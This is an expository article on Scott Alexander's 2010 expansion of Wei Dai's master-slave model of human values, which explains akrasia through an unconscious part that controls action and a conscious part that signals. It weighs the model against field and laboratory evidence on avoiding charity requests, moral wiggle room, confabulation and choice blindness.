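# Yvain's Expansion of Wei Dai's Master-Slave Model of Human Values

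## Wei Dai's model and the dispute over akrasia

The expanded master-slave model is an account of why people sincerely profess admirable goals, act on them only some of the time, and rarely notice the gap. Alexander (2010) presented it in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, posted on 4 August 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The model divides the mind in two. An unconscious part, U, seeks sex, status and survival and controls what the person does. A conscious part, C, controls what the person says, and believes its goals are things like compassion and honor. Alexander compares C to a public relations agency. Because C believes everything it says, other people don't detect a lie.

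Scott Alexander, a pseudonymous American psychiatrist, wrote the post under his LessWrong user name at the time, "Yvain". He later became much better known for the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. Going by the dates in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Scott Alexander* (2022), he had studied philosophy and was two years short of finishing medical school when he wrote the post. It contains no experiments of his own, and in the comments he called it a "friendly amendment" to models that two other LessWrong writers had proposed. The post grew out of an argument he had been having with economists about what drinkers and procrastinators really want.

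### What the drinker really wants

Suppose a student sits down to revise for an exam, believing it is the best use of her evening, and spends three hours on Reddit instead. This is akrasia, the failure to do what one sincerely believes one should do, or wants to do. An economist who looked only at her choices and ignored what she said would infer that she prefers Reddit, and this is called her revealed preference. The student would say she wants to revise in order to pass, and to pass in order to become a doctor and heal people. If she wants to heal people for its own sake, then healing people is one of her terminal values.

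In 2009 a LessWrong commenter suggested that people who complain of akrasia may just be admitting that their real preferences, the ones their actions reveal, differ from the ones they want to signal. (Signaling is acting or speaking to make others believe something favorable about oneself.) The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued something close to this. His example is a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if the man prefers alcohol to his family, he won't admit it, because people pity a drunk who calls himself a fool and recoil from one who says he likes whiskey better than his children, and he can keep drinking either way.

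Alexander (2009), in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, named this the Cynic's Theory of akrasia. He contrasted it with the Naive Theory, which holds that the drinker really does want to stop but something in him interferes. He had once found the Cynic's Theory plausible, but changed his mind after asking which part of the drinker is supposed to prefer the whiskey.

Judging from his own case, Alexander thought the conscious part couldn't be the one pretending. He never caught himself thinking that he loved browsing Reddit and would trick everyone into believing he would rather study. He had also tried anti-procrastination techniques without telling anybody, which someone who only pretended to want to change would have no reason to do. Similarly, people on diets don't get out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or they feel guilty if they do. This evidence is thin, since most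 of it is one man's introspection, and Alexander concedes in a footnote that he could be lying about it to look good. But his secret efforts are still some evidence that he wasn't consciously pretending.

If the drinker consciously believes that he wants to stop, his preference for drink must be somewhere else, and Alexander places it in the unconscious. He draws on an idea from evolutionary psychology, that a person who wants to fool others begins by fooling himself. On the Naive Theory, the drinker really wants to stop, and an unconscious force hijacks his actions. On the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts so that he believes otherwise. In both theories, the conscious mind produces the words and the unconscious produces the drinking. They differ only in which preference they call "real", and so in which part of the drinker we sympathize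 with.

The Cynic's Theory is equivalent to the Naive Theory only if the drinker believes his own excuses, so the equivalence is narrower than Alexander makes it sound. Caplan was contrasting social desirability bias with genuine inner conflict. A drinker who has no such conflict, and hides what he knows he prefers, would drop the act in private, unlike one who has deceived himself. Evidence could refute the version of the Cynic's Theory in which the drinker knowingly hides his preference, and the cupcakes and the secret techniques are evidence against it.

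Caplan had also pointed to the lack of interest in Stickk, a website where people stake money on keeping their own resolutions. The idea is that people who truly wanted to beat their weaknesses would sign up. Alexander couldn't see why this favored the cynic. Signing up is an action too, so whatever keeps the student on Reddit will also tend to keep her off Stickk, and both theories predict few customers. A commenter brought up a more extreme argument of Caplan's, that obsessive-compulsive disorder is also a preference, because a gun to the head would stop the hand-washing. By that test a broken foot isn't an injury, because someone who had one would climb the stairs at gunpoint. The comparison seems fair, since a big enough threat will change what almost anyone does, and the change is little evidence of whether they were in conflict before.

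Once both sides agree on the facts, the choice between the theories depends on what one needs the word "preference" for. Alexander wasn't surprised to find mostly economists on the cynical side, since purchases drive the economy whatever the buyer thinks of them. A philosopher, more interested in thought, might identify with the conscious mind. The choice also has political consequences. His example is a wealthy liberal who belongs to many environmental organizations and wants higher taxes for conservation, but can't bring herself to give up her SUV and is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. A cynic will infer her real view from the SUV, and a naive observer from the memberships. Alexander sided with the conscious mind, on the grounds that it is potentially rational, responds to morality and has experiences.

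### An agent in two parts

In December 2009, Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early proposal for digital money, posted *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Wei Dai, 2009) as a test case for some people on LessWrong who hoped to "extract" human preferences, meaning to turn the muddle of what people want into something well-defined. The comments on the post make clear that they had in mind an AI that would act on the result. Wei Dai described a simple agent with a few human features and asked what their procedure would return if they ran it on this agent. He wanted to show that the agent has two sets of preferences and that it isn't obvious which set should count. Alexander's 2010 post, by contrast, never mentions AI and doesn't ask how anyone would learn a person's values.

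The master stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind and the slave for the conscious parts. The master has fixed terminal values, which are health, sex, status and power. Wei Dai thinks a fairly simple utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, could represent them. But the master cannot directly control what the agent does. It can only influence the slave, in two ways. It can use pleasure and pain, for example by rewarding the slave for finding something tasty to eat. It can also perform what Wei Dai calls surgery on the slave's terminal values, making the slave care about something for its own sake and later making it stop caring.

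The slave chooses the agent's actions and its words. In choosing, it pursues pleasure, avoids pain and serves whatever further terminal values it has at the moment. Wei Dai gives no formulas, but the structure is easy to write down. At time *t* the slave picks the action *a* that maximizes

*P*(*a*) − *N*(*a*) + *V*ₜ(*a*)

where *P* is the pleasure it expects, *N* the pain, and *V*ₜ the worth of the action by its current interests. The master adjusts these terms so that the action the slave picks will also score well on another function, *M*, which covers health, sex, status and power. *M* appears nowhere in the slave's own sum, and the slave normally doesn't know that it exists. Pleasures and pains just seem to follow certain events, and its interests shift from time to time for no reason it can see.

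Wei Dai's example is a number theorist. The master makes the slave obsessed with number theory as a way to gain status as a mathematician, and the slave works at it in earnest. Then circumstances change, and one day the mathematician has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. To him it feels like insight. In the model, the master has found a better route to status and power and has rewritten *V*ₜ to suit. (Wei Dai said in the comments that he had Bertrand Russell in mind, and that he now felt a lot more empathy with people who make this turn late in life.)

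Wei Dai claims that the model explains four features of human preference, and the mathematician illustrates most of them. If asked why he does number theory, he says that he loves it for its own sake and isn't after status. He is being honest, because the slave does the talking and knows nothing of the master. When he enters politics, he can say just as honestly that he wants power only in order to do good. Once he has power, the master no longer needs his altruism and can remove it. This is how Wei Dai explains corruption by power without assuming that the person lied beforehand. The mathematician also likes pleasure but would refuse to become a wire-head, someone with an electrode feeding pleasure straight into the brain, though he can't quite say why. According to the model, a wire-head has little chance of sex, status or power, so the master has given the slave a terminal value against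 becoming one.

The remaining feature appears only when one compares the mathematician with other people. One person is passionate about model trains, another about abstract art or astronomy, and these passions can come and go without apparent cause. Wei Dai thought this was hard to explain without the master-slave model. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* had tried to explain why human values aren't simple, but Wei Dai thought it didn't explain why people's interests differ so much.

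This last explanation met the most resistance in the comments. One reader thought it implausible that a status-seeking master would choose mathematics. When someone offered Isaac Newton as a counterexample, the reader replied that far too few people gain status from mathematics to justify the talent that goes into it. The reader proposed instead that humans have a general tendency to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages, which would have been useful to people who had to learn skills as different as digging and whaling. That explains the variety of interests without a hidden planner. It is a weaker explanation for the politician whose altruism disappears once he is secure, though Wei Dai has no figures on how common such politicians are.

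The same comment contains an objection to the first means of control. If the master could give or withhold pain at will, it would withhold pain whenever pain did it no good, so torture wouldn't hurt. This objection looks right, and it suggests that pleasure and pain are closer to fixed wiring than to something the master operates. The model can do without this means of control, since most of its explanations rely on the master rewriting the slave's values.

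Wei Dai says at the outset that the model ignores akrasia, and its structure explains why it must. The slave decides what the agent does, and it decides by its own values. If the master needs something different, it changes those values, and the slave then wants the new thing wholeheartedly. So the mathematician's values can change, but he can't open Reddit while convinced that he should be proving theorems. If he opens Reddit, the slave values that pleasure more than the theorem, which makes his choice an ordinary preference rather than akrasia.

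### Moving the control of action

A commenter named pjeby told Wei Dai that he had drawn the line between master and slave in the wrong place. In pjeby's view, the so-called slave is mostly a passive observer, abstract reasoner and spokesperson, and it tends to take credit for the master's choices.

Phil Goetz took a similar view in his July 2010 LessWrong post *Alien Parasite Technical Guy*. As Alexander summarizes it, mental conflict arises because the conscious mind, the alien parasite, is trying to take over from an unsuspecting unconscious. The "technical guy" is also the conscious mind, a specialist on the brain's team who wrongly believes he leads it.

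Alexander kept Wei Dai's idea of an unconscious that has a pretty good idea of what it is doing and a conscious part with one special job. He says in a footnote that the model had seemed so natural that he forgot it was someone else's and wrote his first draft without thinking of it, then went back and added the credit. He sided with Goetz on what controls action. In this view, the unconscious acts, then relays the action to the conscious mind as though the conscious mind had chosen it.

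| | Master and slave (2009) | U and C (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of the unconscious part | Health, sex, status, power | Sex, status, survival |
| Control of action | Slave (conscious) | U (unconscious) |
| Control of speech | Slave (conscious) | C (conscious) |
| Control of the conscious part's values | Master, which rewrites them as circumstances change | U, which convinces C that its goals are admirable |
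| Akrasia | Left out | U refuses to pursue C's goals |

Alexander's main change to the model is in who controls action, and it leads almost directly to an explanation of akrasia. The student sincerely says she wants to revise, but U, which has no reason to revise tonight, opens Reddit. Alexander claims to explain only one type of akrasia this way. Caplan and the economist Robin Hanson, whose writings had largely inspired Wei Dai's model, held that something similar explains all akrasia, but Alexander thought there were at least two other causes: hyperbolic discounting (the tendency to give far too much weight to whatever comes soonest) and something in the brain's physical design that he found very hard to explain.

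The change also creates a problem that Wei Dai's model didn't have. If U controls every action and C only talks, it is unclear why the student ever revises, and most students do. Alexander answers that U has to keep up appearances, partly in front of other people and partly in front of C.

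## How signaling to others and to oneself produces akrasia

U cares about appearances because of the job it has given C. Under what Alexander calls the signaling theory of consciousness, that job is to sincerely deny that the person is after sex and status. People who admitted to these aims would win few friends, and most people lie too badly to hide them, so U keeps C unaware of them.

The premise that people lie badly has some support. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, the mental effort of an unrehearsed lie makes liars blink and fidget less, pause longer and speak at a higher pitch. The biologist Robert Trivers argues that someone who believes the lie is less likely to show these signs.

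So far this explains hypocrisy but not akrasia. If U ran every action and C controlled only speech, the person would be a perfect hypocrite, whose words had no connection with what they did. Other people would soon notice. Many dealings between people are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if both keep their word, and nobody makes a pact with someone who never does. C would also begin to realize that it wasn't in charge, after repeatedly swearing eternal love and leaving the next day. It would then sound less certain when it swore the next oath, which would make it less useful to U.

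U therefore supports some admirable behavior. In Alexander's example, a man loves a woman and thinks she would admire someone who wants to save the rainforest. Whether U lets him donate to the World Wildlife Fund depends on how much he wants her, how impressed she would be, how well a donation would convince her that he wants to save the rainforest, and how much it costs. He gives if a few dollars will do, but probably doesn't if the minimum donation is $1,000.

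But if he gives only on dates, and only the minimum, C will notice that too. So when a stranger asks him to donate to save the rainforest, U may give a token sum just to keep C convinced that he cares, which is self-signaling. Akrasia is the failure to do what C wants when U won't support it.

### The price of a good opinion

Alexander lists these factors in words and gives no formula. One way to reconstruct his rule is that U gives when

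*w*₁Δ*O* + *w*₂Δ*C* > *k*

Here Δ*O* is the gain in other people's belief that the man cares about rainforests, and Δ*C* is the gain in C's own belief that he does. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are how much U values each gain, and *k* is the loss to U. On a date, the first term is large. With a stranger he will never see again, it is close to zero, so the second term must make up for the loss. *w*₂ ultimately depends on other people too, because U wants C to believe in its own goodness so that C can keep convincing them.

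The rule explains why people stop giving or studying when they do. In 2010 Alexander put the cost of saving a child in Africa at about $900. Many people would sincerely say that a child's life matters more than a plasma TV, yet they give the collector a dollar and buy the TV. Society expects roughly a dollar, so giving that much earns them most of the approval they could get, and another $899 would add little. Similarly, one more evening of revision would barely change what the student or anyone else believes about her wish to become a doctor, and U would lose the whole evening.

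Alexander also expects people who feel sure of their own morality to put less effort into acting morally, and to dislike anyone whose example forces them to do more.

Nobody has measured the weights, so one can choose a *w*₂ that makes the rule fit any amount of giving after the fact. The commenter Psychohistorian compared the model to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to save a wrong theory of the planets. Testing the rule requires changing one term while holding the other fixed, for instance by removing the audience.

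### Crossing the street

A few weeks before he wrote the post, Alexander saw a beggar and crossed the street to avoid him. This puzzled Alexander, because either he wanted beggars to have his money or he didn't.

Invented numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose U loses 2 by giving the beggar money and 5 by refusing openly, because C would lose some of its belief that it is compassionate. U loses only 0.5 by crossing the street, for the extra steps, as long as C doesn't notice what is going on. So U crosses. But if C realizes that crossing was a way of refusing, its belief suffers the same damage as it would from an open refusal. U would then lose 5.5 by crossing, so it gives the beggar money instead. Alexander reports a similar change in himself. After thinking about the episode, he considered himself unlikely to cross the street again.

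Two commenters thought Yvain was making it too complicated. Blueberry said that beggars smell and can be a risk, and torekp said that even when they don't smell, it makes sense to avoid an awkward situation, which is also why he ignores calls from telemarketers. On this account, the 5 is just the unpleasantness of saying no to someone's face, and the calculation works without any C to protect.

The two accounts predict different behavior once the man notices that he has been avoiding beggars. If he crosses to avoid awkwardness, he still loses 0.5 by crossing and should keep doing it, just as people don't start answering telemarketers when they realize they have been ignoring them. If he crosses to protect C's innocence, he should stop. The post's only evidence on this is Alexander's forecast of his own behavior, but announcing that one will stop avoiding beggars is an easy way to look compassionate.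 The accounts also differ on what people do in private, where there is nobody to feel awkward with.

### Experiments on avoiding requests

Economists have staged situations much like the one with the beggar. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston for four days in December 2009. The ringers either stayed silent and avoided eye contact, or looked at each shopper and said "please give today." Hardly anyone avoided a silent ringer. When a ringer at one door spoke, nearly a third of the people who would have used that door went another way. But the request raised the number of givers by 55% and the amount donated by 69%.

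Only after collecting the data did the researchers learn that shoppers could also use a third door, around the corner by the recycling area. They had to infer how many people used it from the drop in traffic through the main doors, about 800 fewer passings out of some 4,800. In 2013 they went back and counted shoppers with no ringers present. Traffic was steady across the same time slots, so the schedule probably didn't cause the drop. Trachtman and others later found avoidance at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, too, though less of it. It disappeared there when the temperature fell to 0°F, as one would expect if people consider how unpleasant the detour is.

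Andreoni and colleagues infer that most of the shoppers who avoided the ringer would not have given if asked, and that they took the detour to get out of saying no. In the beggar calculation, by contrast, U would rather give than refuse, so crossing saves Alexander's man money. For most of the shoppers, refusing must be better than giving but worse than the detour. The model can accommodate that with different numbers, but torekp's explanation predicts it.

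Andreoni and colleagues considered signaling as an explanation and rejected it. They noted that a silent ringer in a bright red apron, a few feet from the door, offers the same chance to look generous as one who speaks, yet shoppers walked past. They also argued that self-signaling would work only if avoiders were unaware that they were going out of their way. Alexander's model assumes this unawareness, so that objection doesn't apply to it. The silent ringer is harder to explain. A defender could say that C doesn't count it as a refusal if nobody has asked, and Alexander does say that U has to give or take the risk "once the beggar asks." That seems possible, but it is a convenient thing for C to overlook. Andreoni and colleagues preferred the explanation that a direct request arouses empathy, and that people who know this about themselves avoid being asked.

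For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fund-raisers to 7,668 households around Chicago in 2008, for either a local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity. Some households got a flyer the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box people could tick to ask not to be disturbed. Without a flyer, 41% opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, but the flyer with the box cut it by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity, almost entirely among gifts of $10 or less. The researchers estimated that saying no to the hospital's fund-raiser cost people the equivalent of $3.75, and that half of those who gave would rather have avoided the visit.

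Self-signaling can explain some of this if avoiding the door harms C's self-image less than refusing in person. But 12% of the households given the box ticked it, and DellaVigna and colleagues thought this counted against signaling, since the solicitor learns something from a ticked box too. Ticking the box is also a deliberate act that C can hardly miss, unlike drifting across a street, though perhaps C tells itself that it only wants a quiet evening.

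In both field experiments people had to refuse someone face to face, so neither can separate self-signaling from social discomfort. Laboratory games come closer to doing so. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) used a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. The dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Most chose the even split when they could see both payoffs. In another version the other player's payoff was hidden, but the dictator could click a button to reveal it for free. In games of this kind about half of dictators don't click, and they are more likely to take the larger sum.

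Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version with two dictators, in which the third person gets the bad outcome only if both choose it. Each dictator was then much more likely to choose selfishly, because neither could be solely to blame.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title, repeated the test double-blind and confirmed the result, which makes it less likely that players were just worried about the experimenter. The best evidence on audiences comes from *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 7,978 people played a dictator game. Across the countries, players were less generous when they could avoid finding out how their choice affected the other person. Telling them that all participants would see their choice online made almost no difference.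 People prone to guilt responded more to information about their choice's effect.

The audience may have been too weak, since the observers were anonymous strangers who could not affect a player's reputation, as Molho points out in the briefing *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*. Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image*, found that proneness to shame did correlate with giving when players chose in public and others could identify them. When players chose in private, proneness to guilt explained giving, but only if they had no excuse for being selfish.

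So people avoid uncomfortable knowledge even when nobody is watching, which fear of an awkward encounter can't explain. But this doesn't prove self-signaling. They may avoid guilt simply because it is unpleasant, not to protect a belief about their own character.

Much of the ignorance in these games may have nothing to do with either kind of signaling. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had 878 people make several choices each over ten days. When players divided money between themselves and a charity, the chance to stay ignorant reduced generous choices by 12 percentage points, compared with 15.6 points in an earlier meta-analysis. But the shift was just as large when they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain. Only about 21% of the ignorance in the first game came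 from people who fit the wiggle-room account, staying ignorant only when their own money was at stake and choosing selfishly only when they could stay ignorant. Others seemed inattentive, averse to tradeoffs, or selfish whatever they knew. The researchers inferred these motives from patterns of choice, so the 21% is rough, but it suggests that self-signaling accounts for a minority of cases.

The people who were generous with full information and selfish without it scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on a measure of concern for others, which does fit the donation rule. For these people, the two sides of the inequality should be nearly equal, so a small excuse is enough to change their choice. Other people's standards also matter. In the experiment in *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025), players were more likely to look up the hidden payoff after hearing that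 others usually did. This makes sense if C measures its compassion by what society expects, though ordinary conformity would produce the same result.

Even firm evidence of self-signaling wouldn't establish that the mind divides into U and C, because economists have a model of self-image that doesn't require a scheming unconscious. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes a version by Bénabou and colleagues in which it is as though a person has two conscious selves at different times. One acts, and the other looks back with an imperfect memory and judges from the action what sort of person they are. The acting self therefore has a reason to behave well and a reason to leave itself an excuse.

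### Why not just evolve better lying?

Psychohistorian raised the more basic objection that if the problem is that people lie badly, evolution could have made them better liars, which seems far easier than evolving a conscious mind. Another commenter, BenP, complained that without a plausible evolutionary history, U and C can have whatever motives fit the data.

Alexander told BenP that he had described the pressures at work. A person who couldn't signal would be unsuccessful, and one who signaled but never acted on it would be unconvincing. He had no genetic account, but said many well-established things lack one. He conceded more to Psychohistorian, saying that he would welcome a more elegant model but knew of no other that tried to explain mental conflict as a whole without dismissing the hard parts. He had also thought that nearly everyone on LessWrong accepted the signaling theory of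 consciousness, but learned from the comments that he was wrong.

A third commenter, xamdam, asked how the process could have started, since the apes who needed a C to get into polite society had created that society themselves. Nisan replied with an argument from signaling games. As long as C has some influence on behavior, others can take apparent kindness as a sign that a person is at least somewhat kind. If someone had no C but a more trustworthy U, others would assume that this person had a C like everyone else, and would blame the lack of fine sentiments on an unusually bad U. The honest person would look worse than the ordinary hypocrite, so it is better to be partly hypocritical.

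This explains why hypocrisy would last once it was common. It doesn't explain how hypocrisy began, and neither Nisan nor Alexander shows that better lying would have been more demanding. Trivers's argument helps, because a liar, unlike a believer, has to keep both the truth and the story in mind. But it shows only the advantage of holding false beliefs, which a mind that was already conscious could do. The Living Fossils' *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy* likewise grants that it is useful to have one part of the mind that acts and another that makes excuses, but treats why that design evolved as a separate question.

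The model would lose little by giving up the claim about what consciousness is for. The commenter timtyler compared consciousness to a business park that houses the headquarters of the public relations department but where a lot of other work also goes on. The explanation of akrasia requires only that public relations be one of the functions of consciousness.

### Other reasons for not doing it

The commenter cousin_it proposed a test of that explanation. If signaling causes akrasia, people should have less of it when they get credit only for reaching a goal, and more when they get credit for seeming to work toward it. He wasn't sure this was true in his own life. Alexander replied that the model was partly inspired by Michael Vassar's complaint that many people volunteered to help the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, but few did the projects he then gave them. That fits the prediction,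 since people get credit as soon as they offer to help, before they do any work. But it is an anecdote, and it offers no comparison with cases in which people got credit only for results.

The student on Reddit is a fairly good counterexample. Other people will see her grade, and it will affect her status, so U should want her to revise. Yet revising for exams is one of the most familiar things people put off.

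Hyperbolic discounting, one of the other causes of akrasia that Alexander accepts, explains her case better. Suppose she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until she gets it. An evening on Reddit is worth 4, and a good exam result three days after that evening is worth 10. A week before the evening, Reddit scores 4/8, or 0.5, and the exam scores 10/11, or about 0.9, so she plans to revise. When the evening comes, Reddit scores 4 and the exam scores 10/4, or 2.5, so she opens Reddit. Her preferences have reversed without any deception. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on Breakdown of Will* (2017) describes someone who plans to go to the gym but, ten minutes beforehand, would rather stay at home with ice cream. It adds that people throw out the ice cream in advance to bind themselves. Throwing it out is odd if U controls action and wants the ice cream, unless U sees doing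 so as an easy way to reassure C. The notes also mention people who buy ice cream to eat later even though they already think it's a bad idea, which a preference for immediate rewards explains less easily.

Alexander's remaining cause was the brain's physical design. When a commenter described losing a day or two to "I don't care" after eating too much sugar, he said this was the kind of thing he meant, and that his footnote linked to a post about glucose. He later gave up on the popular theory that willpower rations glucose in the brain, writing on Astral Codex Ten that its key results had failed to replicate. He was also dissatisfied with a rival theory by the psychologist Robert Kurzban, that willpower limits what we lose by missing other opportunities. It didn't explain why his brain registered no such loss from ten hours of the computer game Civilization and an immense one from five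 seconds of putting away dishes.

In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, Alexander (2021) offers his own replacement, which has no public relations agency. It treats the parts of the brain as bidders that each submit evidence that their preferred action is best, and the strongest case wins. Conscious reasoning bids for homework because it leads to a good college, while another part bids for computer games because they have always felt rewarding. If the teacher threatens to fail the student tomorrow, the bid for homework gets stronger and may win. Alexander thinks this is also why many alcoholics stop only after they hit bottom, when the case against drinking becomes overwhelming.

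In the 2010 model, C's reasons affect behavior only when U gains something by keeping C or other people convinced. In the 2021 theory, they influence behavior directly, and lose when the evidence on the other side feels stronger. The difference matters most for goals that U ought to share. Looking better should help a dieter with both sex and status, so U has every reason to cooperate, and the 2010 model can't easily explain why the diet fails. The 2021 theory can explain it, because cake has tasted good every time, while the benefits of the diet are still only predicted. But it explains less about why people sincerely profess so many generous goals that they hardly ever act on, which was the puzzle Alexander began with.

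## How the conscious mind is kept from noticing

Crossing the street to avoid a beggar saves U money only as long as C doesn't realize why, and a C that reasoned well would recognize many such maneuvers. Alexander gives the example of someone who believes in saving the rainforest but drives an SUV to work. A fully rational C would conclude that this belief requires biking to work. U would then have to accept biking, or keep driving and make C a less convincing environmentalist, so U is better off if C never thinks of biking.

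But U can't make C stupid in every way. C has to talk well enough to persuade people, and arguing for the rainforest takes much the same skills as working out that one ought to bike. So Alexander supposes that U only partly cripples C, which keeps its language and most of its reasoning but tends to reach conclusions that suit U.

It isn't clear that U needs to keep C from noticing. Alexander also describes people who are too clever to miss the gap between their principles and their behavior, and too rational to accept a bad excuse for it. They are a bit puzzled, call it akrasia and carry on. If C can notice the gap and still believe that it cares, U has little to fear from a rational C. Yet in the beggar case, Alexander expected noticing to change what he did. The difference may be that a beggar wants a dollar, while biking takes effort every day, but Alexander doesn't discuss it.

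The commenter Aryn complained that if U has nearly complete control, rationality is impossible and there is no point in trying. The beggar case is a partial answer, because in that case C's reasoning changes what U does.

### Where C gets its reasons

Alexander suggests that U and C reason with different material. U takes in perceptions and produces actions, feelings and hunches. It can turn the sight of a stranger into lust without putting anything into words. C takes in sentences or equations and produces more of them. They also make different kinds of mistakes. U can drive someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder to close a door three dozen times, while C commits logical fallacies.

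Because U presents its actions to C as C's own, C never wonders who is moving its body. It wonders only why it did something it thought it disapproved of, and it assumes U was right when it looks for the answer.

Suppose a buyer looks at a green car and a red car and prefers the green one. C will try to come up with an argument for the green car. If the red car has a big dent and won't start, C will probably identify U's actual reason, because anyone with common sense would reject the car for those reasons. If U's reason is less obvious, C has to guess, and may be completely wrong without knowing it.

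Alexander admits that this part of the model is fuzzy. But it depends on the testable claim that people sincerely invent reasons for things they didn't consciously choose.

### Movements that feel willed

As evidence for that claim, Alexander points to transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse activates part of the brain from outside the skull. If the pulse makes people move, he writes, they will invent a plausible reason for having moved. His footnote cites *The mind's best trick* (2003), by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, but that paper doesn't report people doing this.

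Wegner describes an experiment in which people heard a click and chose which index finger to move while researchers stimulated one side of their motor cortex or the other. When people responded quickly, the stimulation strongly influenced which finger they moved, yet they still felt that they had willed the movement. They were mistaken about who chose, but Wegner doesn't mention them inventing reasons for the choice.

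Even the influence on choice is doubtful. *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett, 2019) reports that a later team with a better, blinded design failed to replicate it. Thirugnanasambandam and colleagues tried a weak direct current instead and also found no effect, though they had usable data from only 10 people.

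Wegner also describes patients who had the opposite experience. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated their exposed brains, they made complex movements that looked voluntary, but they felt that Penfield had pulled the movements out of them. Alexander allows that some disruptions cut the relay between U and C, and gives convulsions as an example, but he offers no rule for predicting when stimulation will cut it.

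An experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley gives the relay better support. Each participant shared a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and gently steered the cursor to a picture of, say, a swan. Participants who heard the word "swan" one or five seconds beforehand felt more strongly that they had meant to go there. Hearing it 30 seconds before, or a second after, had no such effect. Wegner concludes that our feeling of having willed an act is an inference, which we make if a fitting thought came just before the act and nothing else obviously caused it.

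So the feeling of having chosen can be wrong. Alexander also cites the paper to support giving U control of action, but it is weaker support for that claim. Wegner discusses Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity begins at least 550 milliseconds before a spontaneous finger movement, and that people report intending to move only 350 to 400 milliseconds after that activity starts. But he denies that any of this means conscious thought never causes action. Moving a finger for no reason is also very different from deciding whether to revise for an exam.

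### Explanations from half a brain

The best-known invented reasons come from split-brain patients. In these patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a patient whose left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. When he then pointed to matching cards, his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel.

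When the experimenter asked why, only the left hemisphere could speak, and it had never seen the snow. The patient could have admitted not knowing, but said it was simple: the claw goes with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This is very close to what Alexander says C does with the green car.

Recent work supports the finding that cutting the whole bundle disconnects the hemispheres. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a complete cut and found the classic disconnection. A fourth patient, who still had about a centimeter of the bundle, showed none on any of the tasks. They didn't test whether patients invented explanations. Researchers still disagree about whether the operation divides consciousness itself, and Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) hold in *Visual integration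 across fixation* that conscious processes remain unified. That a patient invented an explanation doesn't depend on the answer. But the patient's speaking hemisphere had lost its normal source of information, so we can't infer from this case how often people with intact brains do the same.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for the same thing in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%.

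Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones they gave for faces they had chosen. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so they can't have been describing their original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as one who praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness and drew no conclusion about what causes it.

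Other experiments have found the effect outside the laboratory and outside Sweden. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, describes supermarket shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then given the other to sample. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. In a Singaporean replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants chose between faces and noticed 16.9% of the swaps at once. They also came to like the faces they thought they had chosen, though the change lasted minutes rather than days.

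People might notice the swap and be too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that. In the study, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. When they looked through all the pairs afterwards, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised.

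Ten of the 41 never spoke up. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. This matters a great deal for Alexander's model because C is supposed to believe what it says, and someone who knowingly justifies the wrong picture doesn't believe the reasons they give.

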